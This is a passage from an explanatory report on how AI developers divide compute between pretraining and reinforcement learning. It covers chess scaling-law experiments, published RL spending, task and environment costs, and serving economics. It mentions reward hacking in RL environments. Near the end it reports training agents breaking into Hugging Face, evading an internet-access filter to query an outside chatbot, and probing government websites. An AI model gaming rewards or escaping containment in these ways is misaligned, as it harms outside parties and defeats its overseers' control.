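where C_pre and C_RL add up to a fixed budget. At the best split, one more FLOP adds the same amount to the score in either stage, so s/C_pre = g/C_RL. RL's share of the budget is then

g / (s + g)

Ord's exponent from the previous section is the ratio s/g. At his value of 3, the best RL share is 25% of the budget. At the lower exponents of 2 and 1.5, it is 33% and 40%. RL should therefore get a substantial share even on Ord's pessimistic estimate.

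Avoiding a very small RL share matters much more than choosing the exact share. With an exponent of 3, an RL share of 15% or 40% instead of 25% loses less than a tenth of the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute. A share of 1% loses slightly more than that entire gain.

The same rule applies to a budget measured in money or GPU-hours. If RL takes 2.5 times as much chip time per FLOP as pretraining, the best RL share is still 25% of the chip time, but about 12% of the FLOP.

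The calculation assumes that both slopes stay constant, so the optimal split is the same at every budget. It also assumes that pretraining doesn't affect how quickly the model improves under RL. Shen and colleagues found evidence against both assumptions.

### Chess in place of language

Pretraining many language models by different amounts and then giving each a long RL run would be extremely expensive. Chess experiments cost much less, because small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. To control exactly what the models had seen, Shen's team also removed any pretraining game that contained a position from the later training puzzles or the tests.

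The stages were the same as for a language model:

1. Pretraining on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. Four tokens represent each move, and the whole vocabulary has 81.
2. Fine-tuning on worked examples. Each example lists several ways the game might continue, sampled from a pretrained model, and then gives the best one as the answer. The model thus learns to reason in chess moves before it plays.
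3. RL with GRPO on puzzles that have a single correct solution. The reward is 1 if every move is right and 0 otherwise.

The team pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They ran RL on four of these sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, covering 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length. Each RL run lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps.

### A joint law for pretraining and RL

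Shen and colleagues describe the results with one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and L is the loss after pretraining. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference level of 10²⁰ FLOP. When C_RL equals C_ref, the bracket is zero and the predicted score is f(L). With a tenth as much RL compute, the bracket is −1 and the predicted score is lower by g.

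The first part, f(L), gives the level the model reaches. The researchers fitted

f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L)

so a small improvement in loss makes a large difference. At a loss of 0.50, the formula predicts a pass rate of 24% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. At 0.45 it predicts 43%. A separate fit to the scores before RL gives 10% and 17% for the same two losses, so the better-pretrained model also gains more from RL. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and this level, already familiar from the first section, strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the reference went from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP.

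The second part, g(N, T), is the slope, or the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. In the fit that also includes model size, ten times as many tokens added about 1.7 points to the slope, and ten times as many parameters added about 1 point. Pretraining therefore both raises the level and makes later RL more productive.

The slope is the less certain part of the law because it depends on where a run sits on its S-curve. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models quickly approached their ceilings and their slopes came out low, so the team fitted the law to harder puzzles. Only the 20-million-parameter models had enough data to fit a full S-curve. Their fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings.

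The researchers tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they also had to predict the pretraining loss, and 1.0 when they used the measured loss. The error rose to 4.8 points when they predicted the runs of the 680-million-parameter model using only smaller models, the largest of which had 200 million parameters.

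### How the best split changes with the budget

For each model size and total budget, Shen and colleagues looked for the split between pretraining and RL that gave the best score. At small budgets, the best split was mostly pretraining, because extra RL couldn't make up for a weak starting point. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller gains and the best split shifted towards RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the best measured split rose from 5% to 32%.

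The team then used the law to estimate the best split when the developer can also choose the model size. They combined it with a Chinchilla-style formula for chess loss and searched about 400 ways of dividing each of 260 budgets, for 13 model sizes. The best RL share rose from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice to about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model did. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the optimum under the loss formula alone for the same pretraining compute, so planning for RL did not require an unusually long or short pretraining run.

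Under the two-slope rule, RL shares of 20% and 28% correspond to exponents of 4 and 2.6, and Ord's figure of 3 lies between them. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Ord's figure comes from a few charts of language models' performance on a mathematics competition. As in the simple rule, small changes to the split near the optimum had little effect on the score. Shen and colleagues are more confident that the best RL share rises with the budget than about the exact share.

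These results are for pass@1. Pass@16 rose sharply early in RL for the smallest model but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones, and sometimes fell slightly. Spending compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on RL. A developer who plans to generate many attempts and check them automatically should therefore put more of the budget into pretraining than one who needs the first answer to be right.

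### What happened to individual moves

Chess also let the researchers see how RL changed the model's choice of moves. For each position, they estimated the probability of every legal move by averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning. They did this for a 50-million-parameter model before RL and at several points during its first 750 steps.

After 750 steps, RL had made the model more confident in its existing preferences on average, but this accounted for only 17% of the change in its probabilities. This estimate comes from raising every original probability to the same power and rescaling, which would reproduce the probabilities after RL if RL had only increased confidence. The best-fitting power was 1.35, and a power above 1 means greater confidence.

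On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that was already the most likely, while the correct one stayed outside the top three. In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the correct move the most likely, although another wrong move kept a large share.

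This helps explain why pass@16 barely changed. RL made some solutions more likely and others less likely. The same finding is weaker evidence for new abilities, because a move with a probability of 4% would turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. Under Yue's test, which allows hundreds of attempts, most such moves would count as ones the model could already find.

RL also widened the model's search more than it deepened it. The model considered more alternatives at each point and proposed better moves, but it still struggled to find lines longer than five moves.

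### From chess to frontier models

Shen's team repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters, pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints, or saved copies, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, then trained it with RL on about 25,000 problems. As before, lower pretraining loss was associated with a higher score after RL, and the slope rose with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

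This experiment supports the general pattern but not the recommended split. All 14 checkpoints came from one pretraining run, in which loss fell as tokens increased, so the experiment can't separate the effects of loss and token count. Because it used only one model, it also can't show how the best split changes with model size.

The chess law can't be extrapolated to frontier budgets either, because its straight line eventually predicts a pass rate above 100%. Chess loss levels off at about 0.412 however much pretraining the model receives, and at that loss f(L) is 68%. For a model with a thousand times the parameters and pretraining tokens of the 680-million-parameter one, the fitted coefficients imply that each tenfold increase in RL compute would add about 8 points more than it does for the smaller model. Even if the smaller model gained nothing from additional RL compute, the larger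 model's predicted pass rate would reach 100% at around 10²⁴ FLOP of RL, less than twice the compute DeepMind used to pretrain Chinchilla in 2022.

A sigmoid would avoid the impossible scores, but it needs a ceiling for each model, and the chess runs provide ceilings only for the smallest model. The missing ceilings also make the predicted increase in RL's share uncertain. If RL approaches its ceiling while pretraining continues to help, RL's best share could stop rising or fall.

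A technical error may also have affected the trend across model sizes. During fine-tuning, the team mistakenly left out an adjustment that helps a model handle longer texts than it saw in pretraining. Adding it improved results after fine-tuning, especially for smaller models, but the RL runs had started from models fine-tuned without it.

Chess experiments also miss much of the value of pretraining a language model. Shen's models learned from chess games and then solved chess puzzles, so nearly all of their pretraining was relevant to the RL tasks. A general-purpose model must also know about subjects that its RL tasks never touch, and choosing the split to maximise scores on those tasks would undervalue that knowledge. The law also omits the cost of running the finished model, and including it would favour smaller models.

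### Starting RL before pretraining ends

The calculations so far assume that a developer finishes pretraining before starting RL. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early RL can start. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, including a large amount of mathematics, and ran RL on checkpoints saved during pretraining.

RL helped surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model of this size, it raised pass@1 on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens, RL alone did about as well as the usual fine-tuning followed by RL, even though the model saw no worked solutions during RL. But between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, runs with some random seeds didn't improve at all. The reported scores come from successful runs, so they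 overstate what a developer could expect from a single attempt.

RL straight from a checkpoint was less effective on competition problems. To find out what would help, Bansal's team pretrained two more models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with an extra 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. The larger model started from a higher score but gained no more from RL, while the extra data made the gain substantially larger. This fits Shen's finding that the slope depends more on pretraining tokens than on model size, but the team chose the extra text for its relevance, which may have mattered as much as its quantity.

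There is less evidence for agent tasks. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a small test of midtraining, an extra stage of training on selected data before fine-tuning. The midtrained model began RL about two points ahead on the software test SWE-bench Verified and was still ahead after 20 steps. But 20 steps were too few for RL to improve either model, so the test shows only that the lead lasted through the start of RL.

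Bansal and colleagues also offer an explanation for the dispute over coverage. When they applied RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on the grade-school problems. When they fine-tuned the model first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that fine-tuning had already trained the model on solutions to the same problems, so RL refined those solutions instead of finding others.

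This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue's team also applied RL directly to base models in mathematics and still saw coverage fall. The strength of the starting model is one likely reason for the difference. Bansal's checkpoints were weak, as was Qwen on BoxNet, and coverage grew in both cases. Bansal's team also stopped at 32 attempts, while some of Yue's base models needed hundreds to overtake their RL-trained versions.

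In Bansal's experiments, fine-tuning also lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, while RL left them almost unchanged. The researchers therefore tried doing both at once. At each step, they computed one update from RL and another from worked solutions, then applied the average. This preserved the model's other abilities and gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one worked solution per problem, but its pass@1 was lower than with RL or fine-tuning alone.

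These results don't show that starting RL early saves compute. Bansal's team trained every version until it stopped improving and did not compare them at equal compute. Shen's team did account for compute, and found that pretraining was the better use of a small budget and that starting RL from a weak checkpoint brought limited gains. A developer might still do some RL early and then return to pretraining, but neither team tested whether the benefits of early RL would last.

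Another approach uses RL during pretraining. *RLP* (2025) has the model write out reasoning before predicting the next token, and rewards reasoning that improves the prediction. The paper tested this on both finished base models and intermediate checkpoints, using between 170 million and 10 billion tokens. The reward comes from ordinary text, so the method doesn't need problems with checkable answers. But the model must generate extra text during pretraining, so a fair comparison with ordinary pretraining would have to count that compute.

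## How much do frontier developers spend on RL, and on what?

Shen's chess models did best when RL took 20–28% of the training budget. In the few reasoning models whose developers have published enough to work out a share, all from 2025, RL took at most about 5% as much compute as pretraining. RL probably takes far more compute in newer models, but their developers have mostly made general claims without figures. Besides compute, RL needs tasks and software environments, which developers often buy, and a run on long tasks can take weeks however many chips it uses.

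### Published figures and company claims

DeepSeek has published the most detail. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the RL for R1-Zero ran on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining the base model on the same type of chip. Khatri and colleagues put the RL run at 3.75% of pretraining, after rounding it to 100,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price the V3 report assumes, the RL cost about $200,000 and the pretraining $5.3 million.

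The share depends on what one counts. R1, the model that most people used, had its own RL stage, which took about 80 hours on the same number of chips. That is 41,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5% of pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counts 147,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than the two runs together, which gives about 5%. All three percentages are shares of chip time. If RL takes 2.5 times as much chip time per FLOP as pretraining, as the timings in the first section roughly imply, then 3.75% of the GPU-hours is 1.5% of the FLOP.

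Before DeepSeek released its GPU-hours, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) used an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's RL, about 20% of pretraining, at a cost of around $1 million. DeepSeek's GPU-hours are too few for that. Pretraining achieved about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, and at that rate both RL runs together come to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of the estimate. The true number is probably lower still, since RL uses chips less fully. Because the estimate was this far off for the developer that discloses the most, there is reason to treat estimates for more secretive companies with caution.

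Two other models used even less RL relative to their pretraining. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours on H100 chips for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute Meta used to pretrain the original base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had 90 RL steps, each with 8 attempts at each of 64 problems. Assuming 10,000 tokens per attempt, which is a guess, that is 460 million tokens and less than 0.01% of pretraining. But both models had first learned from worked reasoning by stronger ones, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, so they show that a developer can follow the frontier with little RL but are a poor guide to how much RL is needed to advance it.

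OpenAI hasn't disclosed any amounts, but the o3 launch chart that Ord used shows that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which was released four months earlier. The axis doesn't specify RL compute, but Epoch AI argues that this is almost certainly what it shows. The first version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25% on AIME. A model with that little training in total would be very unlikely to score that high.

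xAI's claims are bolder and harder to interpret. At the launch of Grok 4, as R&D World reported, Elon Musk described a tenfold increase in training over Grok 3, and co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model. Rivals don't publish their RL compute, so Ba's comparison must rest on a guess. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* restates the company's announcement that RL ran at pretraining scale. If RL matched pretraining, and pretraining was no larger than for Grok 3, the total at most doubled. Musk's tenfold increase would then have to refer to RL alone, which is how Khatri and colleagues read it.

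The clearest 2026 figure for how compute was divided comes from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor says that 85% of the compute in its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and 15% into the open base model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. RL may account for only part of the 85%. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long stage of further pretraining on code before RL for the previous version, which used the same base. In Cursor's earlier test on a smaller Qwen model, more pretraining on code led to a higher reward from an identical RL run, much as Shen found in chess.

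| Model | RL compute | Relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% of GPU-hours | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1, own RL stage | 41,000 GPU-hours | 1.5% of GPU-hours | Disclosed |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 GPU-hours | Under 1% of FLOP | Hours disclosed, share estimated |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% of FLOP | Estimated from disclosed steps |
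| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model | 134,000 GPU-hours (200 GPUs for four weeks) | No figure | Disclosed |
| OpenAI o3 | Ten times o1's | No figure | Company chart |
| Grok 4 | No figure | Roughly equal | Company claim |
| Composer 2.5 | No figure | Up to 5.7 times, including further pretraining | Company claim |

All of these numbers cover only final training runs, not the experiments behind them. Khatri's study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and its longest run accounts for at most a quarter of that. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from press reports that OpenAI, working at a much larger scale, also used most of its 2024 compute for experiments.

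### What each tenfold increase adds

RL spending could grow quickly at first because it started small. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. The table repeats Ord's calculation, starting from the 3.75% disclosed for R1-Zero and again holding pretraining fixed. The last column shows how long a developer would need to reach each step if its total training compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the industry.

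| RL relative to pretraining | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total | Time needed at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 1.04 | | |
| 37.5% | 1.38 | 1.33 times | 2.4 months |
| 375% | 4.75 | 3.5 times | 11 months |
| 3,750% | 38.5 | 8.1 times | 18 months |

The first step fits easily into the four months between o1 and o3, but the second does not. The starting point also matters, because from a share of 20%, the first tenfold increase would already multiply the total by 2.5. Epoch AI expected that within about a year, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute. A developer can delay this for a while by moving chips to RL from experiments or pretraining.

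Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, apparently by cutting back on pretraining. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train (fine-tuning and RL together). With the new reasoning methods, a model pretrained for only $20 million reached the same performance after another $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving in pretraining a rough figure that depends on the benchmark.

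Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI didn't spend the savings from RL on more RL because it didn't have time. A larger run would have needed more high-quality tasks and more experiments, which are slower on a larger model, and competitors were already ahead in programming. If Epoch AI is right, chips were not the main limit on RL in 2025.

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it doesn't publish the training compute of its flagship models, so outsiders can't check the prediction directly. Other evidence suggests that training compute is still growing. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times as much total compute, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. The announcement doesn't divide that total between pretraining and RL.

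### Why more chips don't finish a run much sooner

Because a model generates one token at a time, extra chips let it write more rollouts at once but do little to speed up any single rollout. This matters more as tasks get longer. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated that the average transcript of a frontier RL task was about 100,000 tokens long, and expected it to reach half a million within a year. They run Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks.

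If the model writes the whole transcript at 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes. If each training step waits for new rollouts, 1,000 steps take at least 23 days, or 116 days with 500,000 tokens per rollout. Agents also wait for tests to run and pages to load, and a step that waits for the whole batch lasts as long as its slowest rollout.

*MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that RL on DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 50 minutes per step on 512 accelerator chips, or 427 chip-hours per step. A thousand such steps would take 35 days. At this pace, reproducing a fault that appears at step 500 takes 17 days and 213,000 chip-hours. The paper proposes reproducing faults on a smaller copy of the model with most of its experts removed. The copy needs 64 chips and 12 minutes per step, which is about 33 times fewer chip-hours. In tests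 on a related model, such copies reproduced the main training trends but drifted further from the original as more experts were removed.

The usual way to shorten the run itself is asynchronous training, which handles generation and updates on separate chips so that neither has to wait for the other. Khatri and colleagues compared two versions. In the older one, the generating chips complete a large batch and the training chips make up to eight updates from it, so the eighth uses rollouts that are seven updates out of date. In PipelineRL, which ScaleRL uses, the generating chips never stop, and the training chips pause only if they get too far ahead. PipelineRL was more efficient because its chips spent less time idle. It worked best when training could run up to eight steps ahead.

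In the example above, making eight updates during each 33-minute rollout would cut the minimum time for 1,000 steps from 23 days to about three. With 500,000-token rollouts, the minimum would still be two weeks.

The drawback of this speed is stale data, meaning rollouts generated with older weights. Training can partly correct for this. If the old weights gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current ones give it 0.30, the update multiplies that token's contribution by 1.5, usually up to a cap. But the correction covers only the choice of each token given the text before it. If the current model would have started the problem differently, the rollout trains it on situations it now rarely reaches. Longer tasks make this worse because the model changes more during each rollout.

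Cursor trained Composer 2 asynchronously on long programming tasks, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes two ways of limiting the mismatch. Cursor sends out new weights quickly and in the middle of rollouts, as in PipelineRL, so that at least the later tokens come from recent weights. It also records which experts process each token during generation and reuses that choice in training, because small numerical differences can otherwise send the token to different experts. The report doesn't measure how much the remaining staleness reduces performance.

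### What tasks and environments cost

To train an agent, a developer needs an environment for it to act in, a task and a check to score the result. For programming, the environment can be a copy of a code repository with a bug, and the check can be the repository's tests. For office work, the environment might be an imitation spreadsheet program, and the task might be to build a table of revenue by region.

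Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about this market for Epoch AI's newsletter. They worked at startups that sell environments, smaller AI companies and frontier developers. Their answers, together with a few press reports, give these rough prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely as much as $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | Around $300,000 |
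| A developer's contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* puts the price of a website replica at $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent. Three hundred would cost $6 million. Developers reuse the replicas for later models, so this cost doesn't recur with every run.

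According to The Information, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. If all of it went on tasks at the prices above, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. Compute costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026.

The number of tasks a run needs depends on how often it can reuse them. Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice. At 48 tasks per step, as in Khatri's standard setup, a run of 1,000 steps without repetition needs 48,000 tasks, which would cost $48 million at $1,000 each. If the developer could use each task 25 times, as Tan's team did in mathematics without noticeable harm, the run would need 1,920 tasks, costing $1.9 million. Nobody has published a similar test for long agent tasks. Companies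 with many users can build tasks from real work instead of buying them, and Barber and Denain heard that developers were building more tasks in-house.

Specialised startups compete in this market with older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which already had large pools of human experts. An executive at Scale AI, another data company, said that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This is a supplier's account of its own orders and doesn't show how developers divide their compute.

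Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should pay more per task. They assume 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each and value the compute at $15 per million tokens, the price that xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output. At that price, the compute for one task costs $480 in one run, or $2,400 if five runs use the task. Because the compute costs so much, they say, a developer gains little by saving money with a $100 task that teaches the model less.

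The argument supports spending some money on quality, but the $2,400 figure is poorly supported. It is based on the price customers pay for compute, which includes the seller's profit and measures the cost of training only if the developer could have sold all of that compute. At a fifth of that price, the figure falls to $480. The argument also doesn't establish that spending on tasks should match spending on compute, because that depends on how much more a model learns from an expensive task, and the article has no data on this. Mechanize also benefits if developers pay more. The company expected prices of a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, but the price range in Barber and Denain's later interviews was still mostly below that.

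Quality is still a problem, and both buyers and sellers in those interviews complained about it. Their main worry was reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task. In a code repository, for example, it might find the fix in a later version of the files. Tasks also need to be neither too hard nor too easy. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so even a good task is useful for only part of a run.

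Meeting these standards requires human experts. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write example solutions and scoring guides, and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year. He points to job listings for people who can turn old files into polished Word documents or draft realistic securities filings. RL depends on some of this work because a model that never succeeds at a task has no successes to reinforce. Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts fairly easy to recruit but harder to manage, and checking their work was also harder. One founder said that managing experts and checking their work was the only limit on his company's revenue.

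### Tasks that can't be repeated

Developers can't turn every kind of work into an RL task by spending more money. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that the model can attempt it many times in parallel from the same starting point. This is his explanation for why AI systems have been slower to learn to operate ordinary websites and applications than to write code, although success is just as easy to check in both.

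GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a group of 64 attempts needs 64 identical starting points. A developer can copy a code repository 64 times at almost no cost. But 64 agents can't practise buying the same item on Amazon's live site, because Amazon blocks most AI agents and each purchase would change what the next agent found. The developer first has to build a replica of the shop for the agents to practise on.

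Patel acknowledges other reasons for the slow progress. Models see much less high-quality visual material in pretraining, and video quickly fills their context windows. He offers no experiment that separates these causes from the shortage of replicas. The shortage may also be temporary, because better coding models could build replicas cheaply. Coding models had not solved the problem when Barber and Denain did their interviews, and one researcher complained of many AI-written replicas too buggy to be useful.

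The argument is stronger for work that no one can simulate. Starting a company or winning an election takes months or years, depends on other people's reactions, and cannot be repeated under the same conditions, so a developer could not run 64 copies and compare the results. Patel thinks a model would have to learn such skills from far fewer examples than RL currently needs.

Developers are betting that practice on thousands of tasks will make a model better at planning and recovering from mistakes in general, so that they won't have to teach each skill separately. Patel regards this as an open question. The Scale AI executive told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but has fundamental limits, though his company would sell fewer tasks if models generalised well. If he is right, the cost of environments will grow with the number of skills a developer wants to add.

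### RL runs held back for safety

Developers also paused RL runs for safety reasons in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on RL training intended for deployment, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned frontier RL run remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

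OpenAI paused training again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run evaded a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

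Agent RL is more exposed to this kind of interruption than pretraining, in which a model only predicts existing text. An agent in RL runs programs and uses tools, often in thousands of copies, and training rewards whatever achieves a high score. A more realistic environment lets the agent learn more, but also lets it do more harm if it gets out. Developers therefore have to build and test containment along with the tasks, and a run may have to wait until containment is ready even when the chips are available.

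## Why might more capital make the best models slow and expensive first?

As developers invest more in training, the best model at any given time may cost more to use and take longer to answer, until better chips and methods make it affordable. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Larger models and longer reasoning raise the results that RL can reach, as they did in Khatri's experiments.
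2. Training budgets grow faster than compute gets cheaper.
3. Developers use much of the extra compute to train larger models that reason for longer.
4. The best result at any date therefore comes from a model that is costly and slow per answer.

This version of the argument combines claims from several sources because none contains all of it. The closest is a series of forum posts about AI hardware in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*. The third premise is the most open to doubt, because a developer can also spend a larger budget on training a small model for longer.

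### When larger budgets mean costlier answers

*Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, gives figures for the second premise. It estimates that the compute of a frontier training system grew about 160-fold in four years, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. This compares the 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000–500,000 newer chips planned for one OpenAI site in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the compute a dollar buys grew by a factor of only 1.39 a year, so spending must have grown by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

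Hoffmann's law gives a rough idea of what this does to the cost of an answer. Suppose spending grows by a factor s each year, and the compute per dollar by a factor e. Training compute then grows by s × e, and the compute-optimal model size by about the square root of that. The compute per token is proportional to model size, and each unit of compute costs 1/e as much as before, so the cost per token changes by a factor of

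√(s × e) / e = √(s/e)

The cost per token rises whenever spending grows faster than compute gets cheaper. With the figures above, it rises by 36% a year, or 3.4 times in four years, and longer reasoning adds to this. If spending stopped growing, the cost per token would fall by about 15% a year. The calculation leaves out better serving software and assumes that developers choose model sizes using Hoffmann's law.

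On this reasoning, the best models get more expensive only while investment is growing fast, and Nesov doubts that such growth can last long. He puts the cost of a frontier training system at $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–35 billion in 2026. At that pace, a system would cost about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. He thinks companies would then have to pool resources or stop scaling pretraining, unless AI had become an enormous commercial success.

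Nesov's own reason for expecting expensive models is a shortage of suitable hardware. He argues that a model with trillions of parameters runs efficiently only on a group of chips with very fast links and enough combined memory. Nvidia's older eight-chip servers have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, and its newer 72-chip racks have 14 to 20. When he wrote, few of the new racks were running, and he estimated that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were the largest flagship models. He expected OpenAI to release a model larger than GPT-5 before it had enough racks to serve all its users, and to restrict its use through high prices or rate limits. He thought xAI could offer a very large model at a reasonable price sooner because it had fewer users.

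The restricted period could be short. The first systems of a new generation usually come online several months to a year before most of the others. Nesov suggests that developers use these early systems for RL on a model that the later ones will serve. The model and the hardware to serve it could then be ready at about the same time.

### What makes an answer slow, and what makes it expensive

Speed and cost depend partly on different things. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip startup MatX, explained how in a 2026 lecture on Patel's podcast. (Patel is an investor in MatX.) A provider's chips work on many answers together, and each step adds one token to every answer in the batch. A step takes at least as long as the slower of two jobs:

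compute time = B × N_active / F

memory time = (W + B × K) / M

B is the number of answers in the batch, N_active is the number of active parameters, and F is the number of multiplications the chips can do per second. W is the size of all the model's weights in bytes, K is the size of the stored context for one answer, and M is the number of bytes the chips can read per second. As with rollouts in RL, the whole batch shares one reading of the weights, but each answer has its own context.

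Take a made-up model for which the chips need 10 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.005 milliseconds to read the context of one answer. If memory is always the slower job, batch size has these effects:

| Answers in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second for each answer | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 ms | 50 | 1 |
| 500 | 12.5 ms | 80 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 11 ms | 91 | 5.5 |
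| 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 1,000 |

Serving one user alone costs a thousand times as much per token as serving 2,000 together, which matches the largest penalty that Patel's guest mentions. But it only doubles the speed, because the chips still have to read all the weights for every token. Patel noted that some coding products offered a fast mode with 2.5 times the speed at six times the price. Smaller batches alone could not make the made-up model that much faster. The provider would also have to spread the weights over more chips or use speculative decoding, in which a process that needs less compute drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together.

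A slow mode would not save much because, once the batch is large, most of the remaining cost comes from the computation and context reading that each answer needs separately. Pope estimates that, for short contexts, the batch is large enough when it exceeds about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. He uses a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek's V3 model, which gives a batch of 2,400 answers. But the parameter counts he quotes, 700 billion total and 37 billion active, give a ratio of 19 and a batch of 5,700. Sparser models, which use a smaller share of their weights for each token, therefore need more simultaneous users to be cheap to run.

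Different ways of getting a better answer have different effects on speed and cost:

| Change | Time for one answer | Cost of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| More active parameters | Longer when compute is the slower job | Higher, roughly in proportion |
| More total parameters, same active parameters | Longer, unless more chips share the weights | Little higher if the batch is large |
| Twice as many reasoning tokens | At least twice as long | At least twice as high |
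| Ten attempts in parallel | About the same | About ten times as high |
| Smaller batch | Shorter, down to a limit | Much higher |

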